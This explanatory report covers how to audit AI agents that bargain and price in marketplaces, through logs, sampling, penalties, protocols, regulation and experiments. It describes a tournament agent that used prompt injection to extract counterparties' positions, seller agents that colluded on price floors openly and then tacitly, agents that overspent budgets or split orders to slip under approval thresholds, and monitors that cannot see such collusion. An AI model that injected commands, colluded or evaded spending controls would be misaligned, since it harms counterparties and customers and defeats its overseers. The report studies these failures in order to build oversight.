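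A marketplace with a million records may need to prove that one deal is in the log without revealing the others. It can do this with a Merkle tree. The marketplace hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and continues until a single fingerprint, the root, is left. To prove to the courier firm that the van deal is under the root, it supplies only the one neighbouring fingerprint needed at each level. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, records, so the proof consists of 20 fingerprints and takes up 640 bytes.

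### What a valid record leaves open

A record can be unaltered, attributable to whoever sent each message, complete, and understood by the people who rely on it. The methods above can reveal alteration, at least once an outsider or the other side holds a fingerprint of the record. They also mostly establish who sent each message, but a signature identifies a key, and somebody still has to link that key to a principal. If someone steals the key, or plants instructions in a web page that the agent reads, the resulting signature is still valid. Keys may also be getting harder to protect. In November 2026, three UK regulators warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack that uses it (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026).

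It is harder to prove that a log is complete. Numbered and linked messages expose gaps in the channel that the firms record, but not a phone call, a second account or an understanding that the agents reached without any messages. A firm can make its log more complete by having its infrastructure write it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a software layer between an agent and the tools, data and other agents it deals with. The layer checks the interactions that the firm's policies cover and produces the audit records itself, so they don't depend on the agent's self-restraint. If the firm also blocks every other route out, it can be fairly confident that the log contains everything its agent sent. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built selected parts of the layer in a prototype. The courier firm can install such a layer only on its own side, so its log wouldn't show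 whether three sellers were exchanging information somewhere else.

Cryptography doesn't make a negotiation easier to understand. The log can prove that the seller's agent wrote "another buyer is coming at four", but not that there was a buyer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, argue that a message log is not enough for an audit even when nobody is lying, because an auditor also needs to know what work remains, who is responsible for it, and what evidence justified each change. They keep one graph of what the agents did, another of the work still owed, and a map that links each change in the work to an action and to evidence for it. In the van sale, "inspection done" would count only if the record pointed to the inspection report and to whoever was responsible for obtaining it.

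They compared this system with one that had the same information but only watched. Auditing each step before it took effect raised final task performance by 31 percentage points with real language models and by about 15 in controlled runs. Using the record during the work, instead of just storing it, made a large difference. But the agents were cooperating on one task and had no motive to deceive the auditor. A seller's agent might have a motive, and could supply a correctly formatted inspection report for a different van.

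Cryptography can prove some facts about an offer without revealing the private information behind them. In Roy and Singh's system, every offer comes with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets the other side check that the price is within the agent's authorised range without learning either end of it. Producing a proof takes about 80 milliseconds on a powerful device. A marketplace could use these proofs to confirm that agents stay within their authority without revealing the courier firm's limit. The proofs wouldn't show that $10,600 was a sensible price. Roy and Singh also acknowledge that a counterparty may still infer private information from an agent's behaviour. If the buyer's agent raises its offers by $500, then $200, then $50, the seller can guess that the limit is close.

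In one set of user studies, people gave the agents 27% higher trust scores when they could see a trail of decisions. These scores measure how people felt about the agents rather than whether they could pick out a bad decision. A trail that raises trust without raising understanding might make reviewers less careful.

### How many deals an auditor has to read

Since nobody can read everything, an auditor might read a random sample. If a share b of deals is bad, a sample of n contains at least one bad deal with probability

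1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

If 0.1% of deals are bad, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At five minutes per deal, one person would need 250 hours, or around six weeks, to read the sample. The chance is almost the same whether the marketplace handles a hundred thousand deals or a hundred million.

That calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every bad deal they read. If they recognise only one in five, the share of deals that are bad and recognisable drops to 0.02%, and the chance of finding at least one falls to 45%. As a rule of thumb, for a 95% chance, the sample size multiplied by the share of bad deals and by the share of those that reviewers recognise must be about 3. The table shows the required sample sizes, with the reading time in brackets.

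| Share of deals that are bad | Reviewers recognise all of them | Reviewers recognise half | Reviewers recognise one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 (25 hours) | 600 (50 hours) | 1,500 (125 hours) |
| 0.1% | 3,000 (250 hours) | 6,000 (500 hours) | 15,000 (1,250 hours) |
| 0.01% | 30,000 (2,500 hours) | 60,000 (5,000 hours) | 150,000 (12,500 hours) |

Even a one-in-five detection rate may be optimistic for hidden messages. In the earlier example, no detector could catch more than 4.2% of guilty negotiations if it falsely accused 1% of innocent ones. If 0.1% of deals are guilty, an auditor who reached that limit would have to check about 71,000 deals for a 95% chance of catching at least one guilty deal, and would falsely accuse around 700 honest pairs of agents.

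False accusations are a problem in ordinary audits as well. Suppose reviewers recognise one bad deal in five and wrongly flag one good deal in a hundred. In a sample of 3,000 deals, they would raise about 30 false alarms and catch an average of 0.6 bad deals. Only about 2% of the flagged deals would be bad, so somebody has to investigate each flag before anyone acts on it.

Auditing a random sample of deals helps estimate how common bad deals are, but does less to fix the problem. If a platform handles a million deals a day and 0.1% are bad, a sample of 3,000 will contain only about three of the 1,000 bad deals. If perfect reviewers read 3,000 deals and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. If they recognise only one bad deal in five, the same result only puts the rate below about 0.5%, which could still mean almost 5,000 bad deals a day.

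To catch more of them, the auditor can use a program to choose which deals to read. Suppose a restraining agent ranks the million deals by how suspicious they seem, and half of the bad ones end up among the top 10,000. In that group 5% of deals are bad, so reading 60 of them gives a 95% chance of including at least one. That takes five hours instead of 250. But the other 500 bad deals are of kinds the program doesn't rank as suspicious, and an auditor who reads only the top 10,000 will never find them. The auditor should therefore spend some of the reading time on a random sample of all the deals.

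An operator that knows in advance which deals the auditor will read can alter them first. A Merkle tree can prevent this. The operator publishes the tree's root before the auditor picks record numbers, using a public source of random numbers that neither side controls. The operator then has to produce each chosen record with its 20 fingerprints, and a record it can't produce counts as a failure. If it has destroyed 0.1% of the records, a sample of 3,000 has the same 95% chance of including at least one missing record. This doesn't catch deals that never entered the tree. To find those, the auditor has to collect signed receipts from buyers and sellers and ask the operator to prove that each one is in the tree.

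### When a penalty deters

An audit that catches three bad deals in a thousand can still prevent others if the penalty is large enough. For a firm that weighs the odds, cheating stops paying when

probability of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a seller of used vans can make an extra $1,000 on each deal by extracting the buyer's price limit. If the auditor reads 3,000 of a million deals a day and recognises one in five of the bad deals it reads, the chance of detection is 0.3% × 20%, or 0.06%. To deter the seller, the penalty for each detected deal would have to exceed about $1.67 million, which no court or marketplace is likely to impose for the sale of a used van. If the auditor read 10% of deals and recognised half of the bad ones, a penalty of about $20,000 would be enough, but reading 100,000 deals a day takes more than 1,000 people.

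A good log can narrow this gap because an auditor who catches one bad deal can go back and check the seller's others. A seller that cheats in 1,000 deals gains $1 million and has about a 45% chance of being caught at least once. If one catch leads to a review of the seller's whole history, a total penalty of about $2.2 million, or roughly $2,200 per deal, is enough to offset the expected gain. This assumes that reviewers can recognise the other bad deals once they know what to look for, and that the logs still exist.

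The penalty must also be enforceable against the seller. A seller that can abandon its identity and register again tomorrow loses only what it leaves behind, so in an open environment the largest enforceable penalty may be a deposit paid before trading. A penalty that often falls on innocent firms deters less, because a firm that may be penalized anyway has less reason to behave.

All of this works by influencing principals. An agent owns nothing, and a fine doesn't by itself change the model's weights or its instructions. Telling an agent in its prompt that cheating carries a fine may well affect what it does, but the warning would have the same effect if the fine didn't exist. A real fine changes an agent's behaviour only if it leads a person to choose another model, tighten a limit or test more thoroughly.

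The calculation changes when the principal never wanted the misconduct. Suppose monitoring that costs $50,000 would cut a firm's bad deals from 1,000 to 100. If auditors have a 0.06% chance of detecting each bad deal, the firm can expect 0.54 fewer detections, so the monitoring pays for itself only if each detection costs the firm more than about $93,000. This applies only if the firm is liable for its agent's misconduct even when the firm didn't intend it. If ignorance were a defence, a firm could reduce its risk by not monitoring its agent.

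### Checks before a deal binds

Because penalties come late and mostly fall on whoever can be found, firms have good reason to put more effort into checking deals at the point when an agent commits to them. The simplest check is a spending limit that the payment system enforces. Ordinary software outside the agent should compare each payment with the limit, because a language model can misread the limit or be persuaded by a counterparty to ignore it.

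The next step up is to require human approval for deals above a certain value. Suppose 1% of a million daily deals exceed that threshold, leaving 10,000 for people to approve. The platform needs about 104 reviewers if each reads the whole negotiation, or about 10 if they spend 30 seconds on the final terms. But in 30 seconds they learn only the price, which a program could check against a limit for less money. Human approval is most useful for unusual deals where somebody reads enough to form a view.

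Agents can also get around a threshold without any intent to deceive. If orders above $5,000 wait a day for approval, an agent told to buy quickly may well split a $24,000 order for tyres into six orders of $4,000. A limit of $10,000 a week per seller would stop the third order. A seller that trades under six names would defeat that limit, so the firm also needs a limit on its total spending. The total limit has to cover all of the firm's agents together, since ten agents with a limit of $10,000 each can spend $100,000. Two agents that check the same balance at the same instant could both get approval to spend the same money, so the payment system should set the money aside before an agent makes a binding offer.

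A cooling-off period gives people time to cancel. But if the courier firm can cancel within 24 hours at no cost, it will do so whenever a cheaper van turns up, so the seller will want a higher price or a cancellation fee in return. The added cost may be modest for a van, but hardly anyone would offer such terms for electricity, whose price can change within minutes. As with any delay, a person or program still has to look at the deal before the time runs out.

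Roy and Singh add a check that covers the quality of an action as well as the agent's authority to take it. Before the agent acts, a small model simulates 5 to 10 possible responses from the counterparty, and a second program scores the likely outcomes for fairness, compliance and benefit to the user. The check rejected 9% of proposed actions, and a manual review found that 87% of those would have led to worse outcomes. In 1,000 proposed actions, that means about 78 justified rejections and 12 unjustified ones. These figures don't show how many bad actions the check let through, which an overseer would most want to know.

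### What agent protocols record today

Two open standards show how far this has moved toward practical use. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives agents built by different companies a common way to exchange messages and hand over tasks. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation reports in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* that more than 150 organisations now support it.

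The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed for "opaque execution", which means agents can work together without having to share their plans or how their tools work. That makes sense for rival firms, but it means an overseer can't expect a reasoning trace from the other side.

The messages are also less secure as evidence than one might expect. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a reference for programmers, lists commands for sending and streaming messages and for retrieving a task, but none for retrieving or listing old messages. According to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, including the message history in a task was optional in the earlier version, and version 1.0 defines more precisely when to include it and adds the times at which a task was created and last changed. Even then, the courier firm gets the history as held by the seller's server, so it has to keep its own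 signed copy if it wants evidence it can use against the seller.

In A2A, each agent publishes a card that describes what it does and how to reach it, and the publisher can sign the card. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that this signature protects the card but doesn't authenticate the requests that follow. A marketplace therefore has to add its own way to identify who made each offer.

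The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, goes much further, though only for the purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds of signed authorisation, which it calls mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Suppose the courier firm wants its agent to buy a van while nobody is watching:

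1. The agent drafts "open" mandates with the firm's conditions, such as the type of van and a budget of $11,000. A person approves them on a screen that no language model controls.
2. The agent finds a van, and the seller signs a checkout with the exact terms.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key, which the open mandates name.
4. The seller checks the purchase against the conditions in the checkout mandate. The firm that provides the payment credentials, and the card network where there is one, check the payment against the conditions in the payment mandate. All of them have to do this in ordinary deterministic code.
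5. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts, whether they accept or reject.

Fingerprints tie the payment to the checkout and each receipt to its mandate. If the firms later disagree, an auditor can recompute the fingerprints to establish what the firm authorised, what the seller offered and what each of them accepted. That would settle the dispute over $10,600 and $10,900. A cautious seller can also require a person to confirm the purchase first, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

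AP2 doesn't cover the bargaining that led to the price. It leaves that to the surrounding commerce protocol. An earlier version of its documentation listed real-time negotiation between buyers' and sellers' agents as a long-term aim. Version 0.2 also doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, and it doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or how an auditor can obtain them.

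AP2 treats an agent as a potential attacker, yet it relies on the agent not to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This important rule is meant to stop an agent from using a single authorisation for several purchases. A credential provider should keep its own count, since a compromised agent won't follow the rule.

The budget may also leak. Payment mandates go to the seller's payment processor, and under AP2 a seller can act as its own processor. If it receives the open mandate with the budget still visible, it learns that the courier firm would have paid $11,000. The price of this van is already fixed by then, but the seller can use that figure in later negotiations. Under AP2, agents should disclose only the conditions that a verifier needs, but a verifier needs the budget to check a price against it. The zero-knowledge proofs in Roy and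 Singh's system would avoid this disclosure.

AP2 also requires sellers to sign checkouts with a method that includes a random number. Without it, someone who saw only a checkout's fingerprint could test likely purchases until one matched. But Simmons found that a signer who freely chooses the random number can use it to hide a message. The designers chose to protect shoppers' privacy even though this leaves that channel open, which seems reasonable for shoe purchases but less so for a market in which sellers might collude.

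AP2 doesn't establish who an agent is. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* notes that AP2 ties a mandate to a user's signature or to a key the user has authorised, while a separate Visa protocol handles the agent's identity. A firm that wants to attribute every step has to combine at least A2A, AP2 and an identity scheme, and keep its own record of the conversation.

### What the law requires

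Contract law has to settle whether a deal between two agents binds anyone. In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* as a template for national legislation. Under it, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed each step. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions, and otherwise they count as the actions of whoever uses the system to perform them. So the courier firm can't get out of a bad deal by blaming its agent.

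The model law makes an exception for some offers that a party didn't expect its agent to make. Suppose the seller's agent drops a digit and offers the van for $1,060. The courier firm can't rely on that offer if the seller couldn't reasonably have expected its agent to make it, and the firm knew or should have known that the seller didn't expect it. A log could decide the case if it showed that the firm's agent wrote in its reasoning trace that the price must be a mistake. The court would still have to decide whether to treat what the agent wrote as something the firm knew. The model law addresses who is bound and doesn't specify what a log should contain. It also has no force until a country enacts it.

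The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the tendency to over-trust it, overriding its output and stopping it. Article 19 requires the provider to retain the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system, which must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

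These duties do more to make the record complete than to make tampering detectable. Article 12 doesn't require signatures, hash chains or copies held by a second party. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, because a firm in England generally has six years to sue over an ordinary contract. A company could comply with the Act and still have no logs left to show a court.

Most bargaining agents will fall outside these rules anyway. The Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or such a product itself, or if it serves one of a list of sensitive purposes. Buying vans, freight or advertising space isn't on the list. Some negotiations are likely to be covered because of their subject:

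- assessing risk and setting prices for people's life or health insurance, which would probably include an insurer's agent that haggles over premiums like those in Roy and Singh's tests
- judging whether a person is creditworthy
- making decisions that affect the terms of someone's employment
- helping courts, or bodies that resolve disputes out of court, to interpret facts and apply the law

The duties don't apply yet, even to these systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of purposes and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A company could deploy an insurance negotiator today without keeping the logs the Act will eventually require, unless another law requires them.

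UK regulators have put more weight on who is accountable for an agent. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026 executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop. In a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, one official said that relying on a person to check every action of an agent "is unlikely to be realistic". Another law firm, Burges Salmon, quotes a passage that lists consent for multiple transactions among the biggest open issues. Splitting and cumulative limits are also relevant to this issue, because a person who approves one purchase hasn't necessarily approved the ones that follow.

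In late November, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance even if another company built the system. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls those risks call for, both in real time and under stress. This is roughly how penalties should be assigned to deter non-compliance, because they fall on people who can change how the agent works.

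Firms should also prepare for customers who send their own agents. Albu reports that firms need to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. The FCA asks them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. A bank could answer some of these questions with signed mandates like those in AP2. A person would still need to decide what to do when a mandate is valid but the payment looks wrong.

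Outside finance, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority comes closest to asking for audits of what agents do. In its guidance, it expects traders to have people regularly review their agents' performance, including the prices they quote and how they handle refunds and complaints, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*. It also expects traders to promptly correct an agent that produces unlawful results, especially if the agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers.

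## Experiments on bargaining and pricing between agents

The UK guidance expects traders to review the prices their agents quote. To do so, they need to know what a good price would have been, and the log of a single negotiation rarely contains that information. In a laboratory, researchers can rerun the same market with a different agent and compare the results.

### The same goods sold four times

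Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company set up for 69 staff volunteers in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack in ordinary sentences. They never went back to the volunteers for approval, an arrangement that Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment.

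Four copies of the market ran in parallel with the same people and goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants learned which market was real only after filling in a survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants then brought in the goods and swapped them.

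Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the owner and for $38 when Haiku did.

The participants didn't notice the difference between deals by Opus and Haiku agents, even though the survey showed them their results from all four markets. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

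An auditor reading the transcript of the $38 sale would also have trouble spotting the disadvantage. The transcript shows the agents haggling and agreeing on a price, but not that a better agent would have sold the item for $27 more. Anthropic found the difference only by comparing sales of the same item across markets.

Even a pair of transcripts, one with each model selling the same item, would not be enough to show that Opus gets higher prices than Haiku. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, with Opus representing the seller in one and Haiku in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. Anthropic's reported p-value of 0.011 implies that the gap for individual items had a standard deviation of about $9, so Haiku could well have got the higher price on any one item. An auditor would need about 50 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of that size.

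The estimated effects on price may be somewhat too high because Anthropic randomly assigned the models but not the trades. Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities. The raw averages are even less reliable. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of the same item. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in what the buyers bought.

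The instructions people gave their agents mattered less than which model the agents ran on. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for that, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less. With 69 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

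Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the idea with employees who traded books in six offices. The researchers reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about people's tastes, and less because they traded badly.

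An audit that compares each deal with the agent's instructions can't find a bad deal that fits those instructions. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and the purchase may have fitted everything he said in the interview.

A firm can use reruns to test its own agent. The courier firm could replay its last hundred purchases with another model in its agent's place. It would need a stand-in for each seller's agent, so it would learn which model bargains better against the stand-ins, but probably less about what the real sellers would have accepted.

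### Unequal agents and broken budgets

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models in simulated purchases of phones, cars, houses and similar goods. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the right decision was to walk away.

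As a baseline, the researchers used negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more than in the baseline, and sellers with weaker agents sold for 7% to 14% less. These percentages compare prices, although Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes the 14% as lost profit. The loss of profit would be greater. If a dealer had paid $9,000 for the van, a 14% cut in the sale price from $10,600 to about $9,100 would reduce the profit from $1,600 to about $100. The average price in this comparison was around $1.4 million, so real estate dominates it, and the percentages may be quite different for vans.

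The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. In Project Deal, the effects for buyers and sellers were nearly the same size. The imbalance may therefore depend on the models or on the setting, in which only the seller knew the cost.

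Some agents exceeded the buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so at a rate of 11.8%, compared with 2.7% for OpenAI's o3, the best bargainer in the study, and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker bargainer that also closed fewer deals. A firm therefore can't assume that the best bargainer is also the best at staying within budget. Stanford HAI gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900.

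A spending limit in the payment system would have blocked all of these purchases, but it would not have helped the buyers with generous budgets. Their agents had instructions not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked. The seller then made offers close to that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Someone reading the log would quickly notice this.

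A log is less useful for agents that stopped bargaining. The average discount shrank as the budget grew, and the highest and lowest averages were nearly nine percentage points apart. Agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price within their limit. The courier firm might do better to tell its agent to aim for $9,800 and to keep the $11,000 limit in the payment system, where the agent can't see it. But if the target is too low, the agent may get stuck. With tight budgets, weaker buyers often kept pushing for a discount after the seller had stated its minimum, until the negotiation reached the 30-round cap.

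These models are old by now. *PieArena* (2026) reports that frontier agents have reached the level of MBA students on business-school negotiation cases, based on 167 sessions between people and over 25,000 involving agents. Better models probably go over budget less often, but they don't remove the advantage of having a better agent than the other side. Project Deal found that advantage with much newer models.

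### What worked in a tournament

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) studied the instructions given to negotiating agents. The researchers ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for 451 agents. These agents took part in 180,098 negotiations over furniture prices, a rental contract and a job offer. All the agents ran on the same model, so the differences between them came from the prompts.

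Warm agents, whose prompts emphasised friendliness and empathy, reached more deals and earned more overall. When they reached a deal in the rental and job negotiations, however, they earned fewer points than colder agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal but deadlocked more often. A courteous exchange therefore gives a reviewer some reason to expect an agreement, but the reviewer can't infer from it that the terms are good. The competitors chose their own style, so those who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*).

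Prompts clearly mattered in the tournament, while aggressive instructions had little effect in Project Deal. These results are compatible because the competitors refined detailed prompts over several rounds of testing, while Anthropic's volunteers mentioned a preferred style in a short chat. The tournament was also large enough to detect small effects.

An earlier version of the paper, based on about 120,000 negotiations, describes the agent that claimed the most value, which its author called Inject+Voss. It used prompt injection, planting commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. Whenever the other agent then offered less than it had revealed it could give, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that. The AI agents it negotiated with gave it ratings in the bottom 4% of the field. The agent's author worked for a company that sells negotiation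 AI to large corporations.

Reading messages works well against this tactic because the command is in the text. A restraining agent that screened each message before delivery could remove the command, unless it also worked on the restraining agent. A counterparty has more difficulty learning anything about the agent with the best combined results. That agent reasoned at length about goals, limits and likely concessions before making an offer, and its prompt included safeguards to keep the reasoning private.

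### Checking messages against a protocol

A marketplace might try to prevent bad negotiations by enforcing rules as the agents talk. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, designed a program that checks messages between two agents that communicate over A2A and use MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The program returns any message that breaks a rule, such as an offer that refers to a past deadline. It flags valid messages that look like mistakes, such as an offer worse for the sender than its previous one, but still delivers them.

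In the main experiment, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. Giving each agent all of the good it preferred would yield the maximum joint value of 400, while splitting both goods equally would yield 300, or 75% of the maximum. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials in each condition with two small Llama models.

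| Model | How the agents negotiated | Trials that ended in agreement | Share of maximum value when they agreed | Standard deviation of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
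| Llama 4 Scout 17B | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

In free conversation, the agents did barely better than an equal split. The fixed format raised the agreement rate to 100% and helped the larger model find better trades. Adding the checks made the results more consistent but barely improved the average.

The 90% in the first row understates the agreement rate because the program used to detect agreements missed some. An earlier version of the program had put the rate at 70%. After correcting it, the researchers read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements. In the third, an agent wrote "ACCEPT" under its own counter-offer. A payment system that tried to follow free conversation would have to determine whether that bound anyone. In the fixed format, an acceptance must identify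 the offer it accepts, which removes most of the doubt.

A second experiment tested a guarantee from auction theory. Three agents bid for an item worth 40, 65 and 90 to them. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so no agent can gain by bidding more or less than the item is worth to it. The agent that values the item at 90 pays 65 whether it bids 90 or 80, and a lower bid only adds a risk of losing. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

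The right agent won every time with both models, so an overseer who checked only the winner would have seen no difference between them. In another auction the difference could be expensive. A bid of 75 would lose to a rival's 80, and a bid of 100 against a rival's 98 would win the item for 8 more than it was worth. An overseer can find the error only by comparing the bid with the principal's true value, which a marketplace normally doesn't know. A firm that changes the model behind its agent should therefore repeat its tests, even if the protocol stays the same.

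The trials leave many questions unanswered. The same model always played every side. In a third task, three agents had to share out five jobs, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts, partly because of a design error. The checks cover only written rules, so a false claim in a correctly formatted message would pass.

### Price floors with and without messages

Economists study tacit collusion with the Bertrand game, in which several sellers each set a price for the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. If the product costs each seller 10, they have an incentive to undercut one another until the price is close to 10.

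Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which three to eight agents with identical costs played this game, each seeking to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still colluded, using a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

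A person or a restraining agent with access to the private channel could catch the first case in minutes, because the agents wrote out their agreement in plain English. In the second case there is no agreement to read. Suppose three sellers charge 14 and split 90 customers equally. Each earns 4 per customer, or 120 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 wins all 90 customers and earns about 359 that round, but if the others respond by dropping to 10, it earns nothing from then on. By the third round, it would have earned as much by keeping its price at 14. Every seller can work this out from the public prices.

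The log would show that a seller looked at a public price and then charged the same, which an honest competitor might also do. Reasoning traces may not help, since a seller can truthfully write that undercutting would start a price war and lose it money. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that monitoring the reasoning of language-model sellers cannot detect collusion. The steganographic gap would also be zero, because anyone can read a price.

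Much simpler programs have produced the same result. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts how Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that two pricing programs could learn, from only their own past profits, to keep prices above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it, and then both returned to the high price. Such programs often need long training to reach that point, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists among the practical barriers to using them. Agents built on language models already have enough general knowledge to skip most of that training.

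More competitors should make collusion harder. With eight sellers in the example above, each earns 45 a round, so undercutting takes eight rounds instead of three to become unprofitable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that both theory and laboratory experiments support the idea that collusion is harder with more competitors, and that most work on pricing algorithms covers only two firms. Anthropic's result with groups of up to eight agents is therefore worrying, although the agents were unusually alike.

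Instructing agents not to collude may not be enough to stop them. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also saw sellers drift into high prices without an explicit communication channel. Warnings against collusion often failed as long as collusion stayed profitable and nothing in the market enforced the rule.

### Testing outcomes for collusion

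An overseer who can't find collusion in the messages can look for it in the results. Matching prices are not enough, because identical sellers in perfect competition would also charge the same price. What matters is how far the price stands above the competitive level. One simple measure is

index = (p − p_c) / (p_m − p_c)

Here p is the observed price, p_c the competitive price, and p_m the monopoly price, which a single seller without rivals would choose. The index is 0 under full competition and 1 when the sellers together charge the monopoly price. With a competitive price of 10, a monopoly price of 16 and an observed price of 14, the index is 0.67.

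Researchers know the benchmark in a laboratory because they set the cost, but an auditor in a real market has to estimate the cost. If the auditor missed some expenses and the true cost was 13, the monopoly price would be 17.5 and the index only 0.22, assuming linear demand, the simplest case. An authority that can demand sellers' accounts can narrow this uncertainty, but it grows when sellers' products differ in quality or delivery time.

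The auditor can avoid estimating costs by rerunning the market with one agent replaced. Suppose three sellers have settled on a price of 14. The auditor restores the market to that point, substitutes a test agent for one seller, and has it charge 12 for a single round. If the others cut their prices sharply and all prices later climb back to 14, that looks like the punishment Calvano and colleagues observed. The auditor can also substitute an agent that ignores its rivals' prices and see whether prices generally fall. As in Project Deal, one rerun proves little, so the auditor would need to repeat each version many times.

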